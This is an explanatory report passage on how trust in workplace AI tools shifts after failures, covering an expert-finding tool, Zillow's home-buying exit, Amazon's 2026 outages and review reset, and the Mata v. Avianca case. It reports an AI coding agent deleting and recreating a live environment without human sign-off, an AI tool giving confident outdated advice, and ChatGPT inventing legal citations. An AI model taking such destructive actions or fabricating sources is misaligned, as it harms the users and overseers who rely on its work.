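| Blind trust | No | Yes | Added detail to calendars, project entries and discussions |
| Full distrust | No | No | Opted out, or planted keywords to shape their profile |

These employees had noticed the tool's faults, so "blind trust" is an odd name. One complained that the tool did not properly track the time spent on different technologies. They responded by giving it more information, hoping it would improve.

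The employees with uncomfortable trust thought better of the tool but did the opposite, hiding their calendars from it. In *Four Trust Types That Make or Break AI Projects*, Vuori quotes one who feared that the data might one day be used for some other purpose, "for example, against us". A survey limited to the tool's accuracy would have counted them as supporters.

Sources differ on who manipulated the tool. Vuori's article links manipulation to full distrust. Orange's *Manipulation, mistrust and adoption*, an interview with one of the researchers published on the French telecoms company's website, links it to uncomfortable trust. In the interview's example, some employees who were not experts in machine learning kept posting about it so that the tool would list them as experts. Uncomfortable trust seems to fit that example better, since people have little reason to fool a tool unless they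 expect others to believe it.

### How distrust made the tool worse

Suppose ten people at such a company know a certain database system well, and the map lists all ten. Two of them opt out and a third starts marking the relevant meetings as private, so the map loses three experts. Three other people who barely know the system start mentioning it in their messages because they want to work on projects that use it. The map still lists ten names, but a colleague who picks one at random now has a 30% chance of reaching someone who can't help.

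That colleague may try the tool once or twice more and then go back to asking around. Or they may decide that a map this wrong is a poor basis for choosing teams, and withdraw their own data too. The next user then gets a slightly worse map, even though the algorithm hasn't changed. One TechCo employee noticed experts disappearing from the map in this way.

Even helpful employees distorted the result, because someone who recorded every task in detail could look more expert than an equally able colleague whose calendar just said "meeting". Vuori and colleagues therefore say the added detail contributed to the tool's unbalanced input, along with the hidden and withdrawn data.

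Wary employees at TechCo made the tool worse, whereas the hot stove effect leaves the system unchanged. Distrust that had little basis at the start could therefore be warranted by the end. The usual advice to keep a system running until it has built up a clean record would not have helped, because the tool's record was getting worse.

A loop of this kind can level off or end in collapse. If every ten people who withdraw their data put off five others, and those five put off two or three more, the losses level off at about 20 people. If every ten put off twelve, the losses keep growing until hardly anyone is left. The end of TechCo's tool looks like the second case, but there are other possible explanations. Novelty wears off, and people who have found the expert they need don't have to search again. The researcher in the Orange interview has often seen pilot projects fade after three to six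 months, usually because managers do too little to train their teams. The tool's last full year was also 2020, when the pandemic changed how office staff worked and found one another. The interviews are good evidence that the loop existed, but without a similar company whose staff left their data alone, nobody can say how much of the decline it caused.

### Why better software was not enough

The relaunch worked for a while. Staff had reacted badly to the 2018 version but used the 2019 version more often, so the poor start had not put them off for good. However, people will open a revamped tool out of curiosity, and they can come to rely on it more before they have decided whether to trust it. If the company had stopped measuring after this early rise in use, it might have concluded too soon that trust had recovered.

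Better software could in principle win over employees who thought the map was inaccurate, but it could do little for those who feared how managers might use an accurate one. It may even have given them more to fear. Describing this fear as a lack of "emotional" trust is inadequate, because the worry that an employer will use personal data to judge people is a belief about the employer, and it may be correct. TechCo intended the map to influence who worked on which project, so it was already relevant to careers.

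Weibel, Schafheitle and van der Werff argue in *Smart Tech is all Around us* that workplace technology that collects data on staff produces small, erratic surprises, which remind employees how vulnerable they are. Employees then look harder for signs of whether they can trust their employer, and the employer must work actively to keep that trust. If they are right, it was TechCo's managers who needed to regain trust, and a new version of the software could not do that for them.

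TechCo's managers promoted the tool and explained how they used the data, but use kept falling and they could not understand why. Vuori recommends training in how a tool works, a clear policy on what data the company collects and why, open enthusiasm from leaders, and room for employees to voice their fears. Some of this seems very similar to what the managers had already tried without success. The advice may still be good, since the managers may have acted late or badly, but the study did not test it.

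When a company explains how it uses data, staff have to take the managers' word for it. A technical limit, such as blocking managers from opening the map, would have been more convincing. But managers could not then have used the map to choose project teams, which was one of the reasons for building it.

Giving employees more control might not have helped. In forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were more willing to use a model when they could adjust its output. TechCo's employees could already adjust the tool's input, and their changes made its output unreliable. The forecasters earned more if their final forecast was accurate, whereas a TechCo consultant could gain from a map that exaggerated their skills.

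Trust at TechCo declined through many small disappointments, so the case cannot show what a single visible failure does to a company, and there is no clear date from which to count a recovery time. The loop also depends on a system whose data comes from the people who judge it. The wholesaler's forecasting tool is different, since an analyst's doubts do not alter how a supplier counts bags of compost. TechCo's employees were also software professionals, who were probably better than most people at guessing what the algorithm would pick up. Vuori believes the pattern is common, and the team's early findings on Microsoft's Copilot assistant are similar, but one firm cannot show how common it is.

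### What surveys of abandoned projects measure

Accounts of the TechCo study often begin with an 80% figure. Vuori's article gives it as the share of AI projects that fail, while Aalto University's gives it as the share of companies that fail to benefit. Neither claim comes from TechCo. S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) offers better-documented figures. It reports that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives before production rose from 17% to 42% in a year. The average organisation scrapped 46% of its *proofs of concept*, the small trials run before a system goes into regular use.

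In October and November 2024, 1,006 managers and IT staff in North America and Europe answered the 2025 edition of the survey. The comparison group of 1,001 had answered a year earlier. The main results have a margin of error of about three points, so chance cannot explain a 25-point rise. S&P Global (2025) said in an earlier summary that the trend had previously been downward.

The survey asked what percentage of AI projects in proof of concept the organisation abandoned before production, so it excluded tools that a company withdrew after putting them into use. News reports have blurred this difference. The American outlet SAN quoted the 42% in a story about companies that removed AI tools from live use. One was Starbucks, which had dropped a stock-checking tool after workers complained that it confused oat milk with whole milk.

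The share of companies dropping *most* of their projects can also rise while support for AI is growing. A company that tested five projects one year and dropped two, then tested 20 the next year and dropped 11, would join the 42% even though it had put nine projects into production instead of three. This may well have happened on a large scale, because the share of surveyed organisations using generative AI across the company or in particular departments rose from 41% to 60% over the same year. S&P Global attributes the abandoned projects largely to pressure to deliver quickly.

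The reasons reported alongside the 42% come from a broader question about the challenges organisations face with AI. The most common were confidence in accuracy and budget limits (29% each), staff resistance (28%), and customer resistance and skills shortages (27% each). For generative AI, respondents most often named data privacy and security (38% each) and cost (37%). None of these is a stated reason for ending a particular project. Respondents came closest to naming a cause when a fifth said a shortage of cybersecurity skills had led to a cancelled or failed project at their organisation.

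One result does resemble what happened at TechCo. Respondents whose organisations dropped more projects than average were 36% more likely than the whole sample to name staff resistance as a concern, which works out at about 38% compared with 28%. Reluctant staff may have undermined the projects, as they did at TechCo. But staff may also become reluctant after seeing several projects cancelled, and badly chosen projects would produce both the resistance and the cancellations. The same respondents were 77% more likely to be concerned about reputational damage. A visible failure could explain this, but people can worry about public embarrassment without having experienced it. To show that failures reduce support for AI projects, researchers would have to ask companies when something went wrong and what happened to budgets and permissions afterwards, then compare the answers with those of similar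 companies that had no failure.

### Spending and permission in 2026

The 2026 edition used a different measure, so it cannot show whether the 42% has gone up or down. S&P Global (2026) reports that companies terminated 26% of their AI initiatives on average, and 34% in energy and utilities. The energy figure includes 9% shut down after deployment, so roughly a quarter of the terminated projects in that sector had been in use. Those are the projects in which users could have seen a failure, although the survey gives no figure for how many did. Energy companies still planned further ambitious investment in AI.

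Other surveys also found that companies planned to spend more on AI despite many setbacks. A quarter of the companies in a 2026 survey by the IT services firm Cognizant had suspended or abandoned an AI deployment that year, according to ChannelNews' *Etude Cognizant : 25% des projets de déploiement d'IA annulés en 2026*. Nearly all the large companies surveyed still planned to invest more over the next two years. Cognizant blames the failures on poor data and infrastructure, and it sells services to improve both. TechCentral.ie's *International report shows only a quarter of companies are scaling AI successfully* describes a survey of 1,303 people by the research firm Gartner. It found that 22% of organisations had spread AI successfully across several business units or put it first in their work, and 85% of respondents planned to raise their AI spending in 2026.

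Stated trust, by contrast, fell. De Lima, Johnston and Malin (2026) report in *The AI and labor landscape 2026* that 46% of respondents completely or mostly trusted AI models from outside suppliers, down from 66% in 2023. The models improved greatly over those years, so worse performance cannot explain the drop. Respondents may have lost some early illusions, as participants in the airline experiment did.

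Executives can fund AI generously while limiting what it is allowed to do. In about half of the AI projects that De Lima and colleagues asked about, the AI only supplied information or recommendations and people made the decisions. Only 22% were meant to let the AI act without human intervention. The survey results don't show how many companies had allowed more autonomy and withdrawn it after an error, and how many had never allowed it.

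## Zillow's exit from automated home buying

In November 2021 the American property website Zillow closed Zillow Offers, a business that bought houses using the company's own price forecasts and resold them a few months later. Rich Barton, the chief executive, closed it even though he thought Zillow could fix its forecasts in most places. Zillow's executives explained to investors how they reached the decision, which surveys of abandoned AI projects seldom record.

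### How Zillow Offers priced a house

Since 2006 Zillow has published the Zestimate, a computer estimate of a home's current value. In 2021 its median error was 2% for homes listed for sale and 6.9% for unlisted homes, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Errors of that size did little harm on a website that made money by charging estate agents for leads.

In 2018 Zillow followed two younger companies, Opendoor and Offerpad, into *iBuying*, which means making homeowners a quick cash offer, doing light repairs and reselling. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022), an order by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in a shareholder lawsuit, sets out the shareholders' account of how Zillow priced its offers. When an owner asked for an offer, a pricing expert adjusted the Zestimate, Zillow's estimate of the home's value. Computer models then estimated how long the house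 would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. The offer therefore depended on both an estimate of the current value and a separate forecast of the resale price.

At first, local estate agents proposed a price, staff compared it with the algorithm's, and a team in Seattle vetted the offer. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that under Barton, who became chief executive in 2019, Zillow cut back these checks to send offers out faster. From February 2021, Zillow used the Zestimate itself as the opening offer in some areas, with no pricing expert involved.

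In Zillow's *Z Q3 2021 Earnings Call* (2021), Barton said the company had wanted to be a market maker, meaning a dealer that earns money from turnover, not from betting on prices. It aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even, which required accurate forecasts three to six months ahead. Suppose a house is worth $400,000 now, and Zillow expects rising prices to let it sell the house for $420,000 in four months. It makes an offer that would let it break even at that price. If prices rise by 1% instead of 5%, the house sells for $404,000 and Zillow loses $16,000, about 4% of the sale price.

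Errors about individual houses partly cancel out. If Zillow misjudged 10,000 houses by about 7% each, some too high and some too low, the average error would be less than 0.1%. But a wrong forecast of the whole market affects every house in the same direction. 10,000 houses like the one in the example would lose $160 million, and buying more would increase the loss without improving the forecast. Even the individual errors may not cancel out fully, because owners know their homes and are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer sold to it.

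### From record buying to closure

In early 2021 house prices rose faster than Zillow's models predicted, so its offers were too low and it bought fewer houses than it wanted. Those it did buy were unusually profitable. Zillow's *Z Q2 2021 Earnings Call* (2021) reports a margin of 5.76% before interest, nearly three times the upper limit of the target. Zillow bought a record 3,805 houses that quarter, but its goal was 5,000 a month.

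The company responded by raising its offers. Barton told investors in August that Zillow had been testing how owners reacted to higher prices and was "back on track" to reach its goal. The finance chief, Allen Parker, credited an improved Zestimate. The shareholders, however, allege that from about June to August managers added an average of 4% to 8% to the prices the algorithm and the analysts had suggested. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024), a later order by the same court, describes increases of up to 7%. Staff called the effort Project Ketchup because, as Inman (2021) reported, Zillow was trying to catch up with Opendoor.

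In the third quarter Zillow bought 9,680 houses and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Contractors could not renovate them fast enough, and the shareholders allege that many turned down work because Zillow had cut its rates. The median time Zillow held a house before selling it rose from about 50 days in March to 84 in October. Zillow therefore paid more interest and taxes, and prices had more time to move away from the forecast.

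The business closed about two weeks after the first public sign of trouble:

| Date in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Bloomberg reported that Zillow would stop buying more houses until the end of the year |
| 18 October | Zillow confirmed the pause and blamed a renovation backlog and shortages of labour and supplies |
| 31 October | Analysts at KeyBanc reported that Zillow was listing many houses for less than it had paid |
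| 1 November | Bloomberg reported that Zillow wanted to sell about 7,000 houses for roughly $2.8 billion |
| 2 November | Zillow announced the closure |

When it announced the closure, Zillow (2021) also announced a write-down of about $304 million for the third quarter, because it had paid more for houses than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it had not yet finished buying, and planned to cut about a quarter of its staff. Barton said Zillow was closing the business because "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated".

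Zillow had stopped buying homes once before, early in the pandemic, then resumed and exceeded its earlier pace. Nothing it said on 18 October suggested that this pause would end differently.

### What caused the loss

Parker told analysts that the forecasts had lagged behind the rapid rise in prices early in the year and had then failed to anticipate how sharply the rise would slow. When an analyst on the call pointed out that the main house price indices were still going up and asked how much of the trouble came from the market and how much from forecasting, Barton said it was forecasting.

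That answer leaves out what managers did with the forecasts. Bloomberg Businessweek, drawing on current and former employees and competitors, concluded that neither bad data nor faulty code had caused the business to fail. According to the shareholders' figures, Zillow earned 5.76% per house in the second quarter. By a rough calculation, paying 4% more for the same houses would have cut that to about 2%, within the target, and paying 8% more would have produced a loss of about 2%. The increases were therefore defensible as long as prices kept rising as fast as they had in the spring.

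Zillow expected to lose between 5% and 7% per house in the fourth quarter, a swing of about 12 percentage points in six months. Increases of 4% to 8% would account for between a third and two-thirds of that swing, and slower price growth and longer holding times could explain the rest. If the allegations are true, Zillow's own managers caused some of the volatility that Barton took as proof that house prices are unpredictable. Nobody has proved the allegations at trial, and Zillow denied fraud. A judge deciding whether a lawsuit may proceed has to assume that its allegations are true.

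An unusual market cannot be the whole explanation either, because competitors faced it too. Redfin, another property company that bought houses, began making more conservative offers in March, just before Zillow raised its own. Opendoor stayed in the business, and both Opendoor and Offerpad had record revenue in the third quarter of 2021, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Record revenue is weak evidence that they priced houses better, because Zillow's revenue from houses that quarter was more than six times as high as a year earlier, yet the business lost $422 million before tax. Neither competitor was profitable yet, but the comparison shows that the same conditions didn't force every company out.

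Giving up was also much easier for Zillow than for Opendoor. Buying houses was Opendoor's main business, whereas Zillow had a profitable website that was paying for the experiment. In the third quarter, the website and its related services earned $207 million before interest, tax and some other costs, while the house business lost $381 million on the same measure. Zillow could close the house business and remain a large company.

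### Why Zillow did not repair the forecasts

Barton told analysts that Zillow could blame freak events, adjust its models and continue, but that it would be naive to expect no more such events. He said the company could not solve the problem of how much capital the business would have to put at risk. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, he told employees that Zillow Offers had to be at least ten times as large to succeed. If a business ten times the size had made the same percentage error, the third-quarter write-down alone would have been about $3 billion, compared with the $3.2 billion Zillow had in cash and investments.

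The argument is sound if the business needed to be that large. In August, Zillow's public goal was still 5,000 houses a month, and in the third quarter it was already buying about 3,200 a month. Buying ten times as many would have far exceeded that goal. Perhaps the executives had worked out that a business of the planned size would never be profitable, or perhaps the figure in the letter to staff was exaggerated. Zillow could also have stayed small, limited how far managers could raise an offer and accepted slower growth. Barton objected that a small business could not offer sellers a competitive price and still make a profit.

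More experience would not have settled the matter quickly. Zillow had bought thousands of houses, but those bought in the same quarter depended on the same market, so three and a half years had produced only about 14 separate results. That period included a pandemic, a frozen housing market and a record rise in prices. Nobody could tell from this record whether a 12-point swing happens every few years or once in a generation. The executives' distrust was therefore largely warranted, whatever changes the engineers might have made to the model.

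Testing a repaired model without buying houses would have shown how well it predicted the market, but not which owners would accept an offer that was too high. It also would not have reduced the capital required. Barton had decided that even a much better model would not make the business safe enough, whereas the wholesaler's board wanted to know whether its tool worked.

Zillow (2022) told shareholders in February that it was selling the remaining houses faster and on better terms than expected. Management said it felt even more confident that leaving had been right. This was consistent with Barton's reasoning, since a loss smaller than forecast is also a forecasting error, and the company did not want to depend on luck. But if good and bad results both counted in favour of the decision, it is hard to see what result could have reversed it, particularly after Zillow had announced the staff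 cuts.

### What Zillow still uses AI for

Zillow did not return to buying houses. Five years after the closure, Zillow (2026) reported revenue from its services to buyers, sellers and agents, from mortgages and from rentals, but none from selling houses it owned. There is therefore no recovery time to measure for Zillow Offers.

The exit still costs Zillow money. Its shares fell 32% over two days in November 2021, and shareholders sued, arguing that executives' statements had been too optimistic. In October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million without admitting wrongdoing (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). The settlement still needed a judge's approval. Insurance was to cover about $48 million, and the remaining $165 million or so turned the third quarter of 2026 into a loss.

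In their lawsuit, the shareholders alleged that Zillow had attributed its growth to better models and strong demand when managers had actually achieved it by overpaying for homes. If they were right, Zillow had failed in integrity as well as competence, and better forecasts alone could not have repaired the failure of integrity.

Zillow kept the Zestimate, and in the call announcing the closure Barton described improving it as fundamental to the company's audience and brand. Miller, in *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties’ Value Benefitted Market*, reports on a study by researchers at three universities which found that the Zestimate had benefited the American housing market overall. Traffic to Zillow's sites and apps fell only slightly, from an average of 229 million monthly users in the second quarter of 2021 to 215 million in the third quarter of 2026. These figures are weak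 evidence of trust in the Zestimate, because many people visit to look at houses for sale, but they show no sign of serious spillover from the home-buying failure.

Zillow has since expanded its use of AI. Meenan's *Zillow Cites ‘First Mover Advantage’ With ChatGPT Integration* (2025) reports that in 2025 the company put its app inside ChatGPT, where users can search for homes, contact an agent and look into financing. Zillow also offers agents virtual staging, which uses AI to furnish rooms in pictures. By the summer of 2026, about 20% of signed-in users had access to its AI Mode feature. MarketBeat's *Zillow Group Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) reports that people who used it contacted agents at nearly three times the rate of others, though keen buyers may be more likely to try it.

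The executives' distrust was therefore narrow and did not extend to algorithms in general, or even to automated valuation. Barton told analysts that Zillow lacked "enough confidence to put our own capital at risk that we don't have to". The Zestimate is an easier case because it estimates a home's value today rather than its price in six months, and Zillow does not end up owning the house when the estimate is wrong. Its survival shows only that the executives still trusted a related model whose errors cost the company much less, not that they still trusted long-range forecasts.

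Zillow still puts some money into housing. It lent home buyers $2.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but its mortgage business relies on reselling the loans to other investors.

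## Amazon's 2026 retail outages and the extra code reviews

After a run of outages in early 2026, Amazon reportedly tightened the checks on changes to its most important retail systems for 90 days. It kept writing software with AI, whereas Zillow had closed the business that relied on its failed forecasts. Amazon and the press disagree about how much AI contributed to the outages, so it is harder to tell what the company's executives had stopped trusting.

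When the trouble began, Amazon was urging its engineers to use AI more. In July 2025 it had released Kiro, a coding agent that can make changes to a system as well as suggest code. Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) describes a November memo telling engineers that the company did not plan to support additional coding tools from outside suppliers. Amazon also wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to Telecom Live's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*.

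### From a billing tool to the checkout

In mid-December 2025 a fault interrupted Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), use to track their spending. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, which drew on four people familiar with the incident, engineers had let Kiro make changes, its chosen fix was to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. It affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, in mainland China. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption.

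The retail failures were much larger. On 2 March 2026, shoppers saw wrong delivery times at checkout. NDTV, citing Business Insider's report on internal documents, reported about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders worldwide, and named Amazon's AI coding assistant, Q, as one of the causes.

Three days later, the website and app failed for nearly six hours, and customers could not pay, see prices or open their accounts, according to Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages*. The same internal documents attribute 6.3 million lost orders to this outage. Someone had deployed a change without formal documentation and approval. The figures are Amazon's internal estimates as reported by the press, and some of those shoppers presumably bought the same things later.

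### Two accounts of the cause

Amazon's retail technology managers discussed the outages at their weekly meeting on 10 March. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, a briefing note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each had spread widely, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the reference to AI had disappeared before the meeting.

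Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company still calls the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems let one team's mistake spread further than it should have.

That description understates the tool's part in the mistake. The engineer might have made the same mistake after reading the wiki directly, but someone who opens an old page can see when a colleague last edited it, and an AI tool's answer may omit that date. If the tool's answer didn't indicate that its source was old, this was a confident error. Neither side has made the advice public, so nobody outside Amazon can check.

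The company gives a similar explanation for December. It blames a wrongly configured role, which is a set of access permissions, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The permissions explain how much damage was possible, but not why Kiro deleted the environment, which an engineer with the same permissions might have hesitated to do. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work without human intervention and that the resulting outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

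The two accounts of the March outages are closer than they appeared in the headlines. The 2 March incident appears to be the one in which an AI tool misled an engineer, and it accounts for about 2% of the 6.42 million orders reportedly lost on the two days. The other 98% were lost after a change that had skipped the approval process. Amazon says AI did not write that change.

AI can contribute to an outage without writing the faulty line. If engineers use it to produce more code, reviewers have more to check and may miss faults in handwritten changes too. NDTV reports that the larger volume of code had caused problems in Amazon's review process. But the company had also cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. Techzine reports that engineers told the Financial Times the cuts had left them dealing with more urgent incidents, though Amazon disputes the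 connection. Because the volume of code rose while staff numbers fell, the timing of the outages is not enough to tell which mattered more.

Someone may have deleted the reference because the claim turned out to be wrong, or because they wanted to keep AI out of the record. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to prefer "user error" as the explanation. Engineers who believed the deletion was meant to keep AI out of the record would see an integrity failure, and fewer mistakes by Kiro would not change their minds.

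### A reset with an end date

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the retail site's technology, told staff that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the site. The reported "code safety reset" was to last 90 days and cover roughly 335 systems whose failure directly affects customers. Engineers had to record each change in an internal documentation and approval tool and get two people to review it. An automated system also checked the code against Amazon's central reliability rules. The reported controls also included audits by senior managers.

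The Financial Times reported a different rule, under which junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents this as fact, but Amazon denies introducing this rule or any other new approval requirement for engineers working with AI tools.

Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* reports both the reset and the company's denials, which are compatible if one reads the denials narrowly. A rule requiring two reviewers for every change to a critical system applies equally to code written by hand and code written with AI tools, so it affects engineers who use those tools without singling them out.

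If the reset began at about the time of the meeting, it was due to end around 8 June. Neither Amazon nor the outlets that covered the reset seem to have said whether it ended then, was extended or became permanent, so the recovery time is unknown. Treadwell promised "more durable solutions" that would combine AI agents with fixed, rule-based checks, so Amazon apparently expected software to take over at least some of the extra checking.

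With an end date, somebody has to decide whether the controls are still worth having. The wholesaler's board in the invented example had no such date. But 90 days is a short time to learn about rare events. By the formula for a clean record, 90 days without a major outage give a 95% upper bound of 3/90 a day, or one major outage a month, which is far too many for a shop of Amazon's size. Every change in those 90 days would also have had two reviewers, so the clean record would be weaker evidence about what happens with only one.

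After the small December interruption to a billing tool, Amazon made peer review compulsory for access to live systems and mentioned no end date. The control it introduced after losing millions of orders was only temporary, perhaps because two reviews of every change to 335 busy systems take up a lot of engineers' time.

### What a second reviewer costs

The size of this oversight burden depends mainly on how many changes engineers make and how long each extra check takes. The figures below are assumptions, not Amazon's own numbers:

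- Five engineers work on each of the 335 systems, which makes 1,675 engineers.
- One review was already compulsory, so only the second is new.
- The second reviewer spends 20 minutes on each change, and its author spends ten minutes on the extra documentation.
- An hour of an engineer's time costs $100.
- A change waits half a working day for its second review.

The number of changes per engineer comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. Between early 2025 and April 2026, as these developers took up AI tools, their average output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 proposed changes a month, or from roughly five a week to ten.

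| | 5 changes per engineer a week | 10 changes per engineer a week |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a week on all 335 systems | 8,375 | 16,750 |
| Extra time per engineer a week | 2.5 hours | 5 hours |
| Extra labour a week, in full-time engineers | about 105 | about 209 |
| Labour cost over 90 days | $5.4 million | $10.8 million |
| Changes waiting for a second review at any time | about 840 | about 1,675 |

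The last row is the number of changes per working day multiplied by the half day each one waits. The delay is also a risk, because some of the waiting changes would repair faults.

At the higher rate, the extra checks take five hours of a 40-hour week. If that time came entirely out of the engineers' own coding, each would make about nine changes a week instead of ten. Amazon would then lose only about a fifth of the extra output that AI had brought. The reset would also be cheap compared with an outage. Its labour cost of $10.8 million is about $1.70 for each of the 6.3 million orders lost on 5 March. If the reset prevented one such outage, it would cover that cost as long as each lost order cost Amazon more than $1.70. The audits and delays would add to the bill, but they would have to be very expensive to change that conclusion.

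A rule that applies to every change also takes more of engineers' time as AI raises output. Second reviews that took up 6% of an engineer's week before AI take up 12.5% after it. Amazon imposed its reset as this burden was growing, which gives managers more and more reason to drop the rule or have software do the reviews.

### Reviewers who stop reading

The 20-minute review is the most doubtful assumption in the estimate. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the volume of code grew without an outage to force managers to protect reviews. In June 2025 its technology chief set a goal of doubling output within a year, measured in *pull requests*, the proposed code changes that developers submit for review before they go into the product. The developers reached the goal in about ten months. By then the total number of pull requests had tripled but the number of reviewers had grown by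 only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with.

The company coped mainly by having software review code. The share of changes that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes on which a human reviewer commented also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

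Changes labelled as AI-authored also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval than the same author's other changes of the same size in the same month. They did not go through more rounds of revision. The label was not assigned at random, so these changes may have been harder to judge in ways the researchers could not measure.

None of this produced an obvious fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers who made AI-written changes were no more likely to follow them with bug fixes than with new features. However, He and colleagues warn that such measures miss incidents and defects, so these results do not necessarily mean that the second reviewer at Amazon was a waste of time. A company that makes 16,750 changes a week could have one disastrous change a month without a visible effect on its reversal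 rate. The single unapproved change of 5 March would have counted as one reversal, the same as a change reversed because it misspelt the text on a button.

Two hurried reviewers can catch fewer faults than one careful reviewer. Suppose a reviewer who reads a change properly has a 40% chance of spotting a dangerous fault. If a doubled workload leads each reviewer to read only half of the changes properly and approve the rest unread, each catches 20% of the dangerous faults. Two such reviewers working independently catch 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%, slightly fewer than the careful reviewer alone. They catch even fewer if the second reviewer relaxes because a colleague has already approved the change. The reset could therefore work only if Amazon also gave its engineers time for the reviews, and the job cuts made that harder.

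In experiments by Longoni and colleagues, describing human oversight was enough to stop distrust from spreading to a second algorithm. A rule that requires two approvals may reassure executives in the same way, but the approval log would look the same whether or not anyone had read the code.

### AI use after the outages

Amazon's engineers kept using AI heavily. In May, two months after the outages, Fortune (2026) reported that employees still felt "so much pressure" to use the tools. Some had been running AI agents on pointless tasks to climb Kirorank, an internal leaderboard that ranked staff by how much AI they used.

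Amazon closed the leaderboard at the end of May. It said the ranking had achieved its goal of getting people to use AI, but employees told 404 Media they suspected that cheating and wasted money had prompted the decision. The Miami Herald reports that Amazon replaced the leaderboard with a measure of AI-assisted code that goes into use. Treadwell, who had announced the reset in March, now asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

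At about the same time, after staff complained about restrictions on outside tools, Amazon gave its engineers access to Anthropic's Claude Code, with OpenAI's Codex due to follow a week later. According to Tangermann's *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*, the company said that 83% of its engineers were using Kiro. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 80% target, which was for weekly use of AI for coding, and it doesn't show whether use had dipped in March. But it does rule out anything like the wholesaler's drop from 100 forecasts a day to ten.

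In October Amazon revised its guidance on what it expects of software engineers. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) tells them that AI will be "at the center" of good practice, whatever else changes, and that anyone who has not yet adopted it should do so as soon as possible. Terkowitz calls counts of AI usage and code changes deeply flawed, mainly because they are "disconnected from what matters", and warns that treating them as targets could raise costs and complexity, but adds that they still correlate well with the results that matter.

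According to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the memo says engineers who find that AI does not help them should document why, since this is "a finding, not a failing". It also encourages managers to ask the lightest users on their teams why they use AI so little, and to check whether the heaviest users are producing correspondingly more. An engineer who distrusts Kiro can therefore say so, but will probably have to explain why to a manager.

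### Trust in AI or in unchecked changes

Amazon's engineers continued to use AI heavily, but they had less freedom, at least for a time, to change critical systems without extra review. This avoids the hot stove effect, because engineers who keep using the tools continue to learn how good they are.

However, high use is weak evidence of what executives believe, because they had set the usage targets themselves and employees may have complied without trusting the tools. Public praise is even weaker evidence. ITPro's *While the engineers slept, the agents kept building* quotes the head of AWS in Britain on how much its developers gain from Kiro, but she was speaking at an event for the company's customers. Amazon also planned to invest roughly $200 billion in 2026, up from $131 billion the year before, but this shows little about its coding tools because much of the money pays for computing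 capacity that it rents to others.

Actions inside the company are more informative, and they suggest that managers had not lost trust in AI-written code. Within three months of the outages, Amazon gave its engineers two more coding agents. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company also let a small AWS team take a new AI model from idea to public release in less than a week. That does not show that executives would accept the same speed for changes to the checkout, because a new product can fail without stopping customers from buying goods.

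On the available evidence, Amazon's executives mainly lost trust in unchecked changes, more than in AI itself. The disputed sign-off rule would be the best evidence of what they distrusted, but reports of it differ. The Financial Times reported that extra approval was required only for AI-assisted changes, which would suggest distrust of AI in particular. Business Insider described a reset that required it for every change to a critical system, which would suggest a wider concern about unchecked changes. Amazon has flatly denied the AI-specific rule, and the wider one fits the outage of 5 March, in which a missing approval did far more damage than bad advice from a wiki had done three days earlier. Treadwell reportedly said that safeguards for AI were not yet fully established, which suggests some doubt about the tools as well, but he added checks and kept the tools.

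## Courts after the first invented citations

The extra review that Amazon reportedly ordered applied to every change to a critical system, whether or not AI had helped write it. Courts faced a similar choice when lawyers began citing cases that chatbots had made up. They could write rules about AI or enforce the older duty to check every citation. American judges began with rules about AI, but several of the newest rules cover all citations, however the lawyer found them.

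### The invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because he had missed a two-year deadline. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses that deadline. Judge Castel recounts in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 opinion that penalised the lawyers, that Schwartz's firm had only limited access to federal cases through its research service. Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and thought was a "super search engine". It made up cases when he asked for ones that supported his argument.

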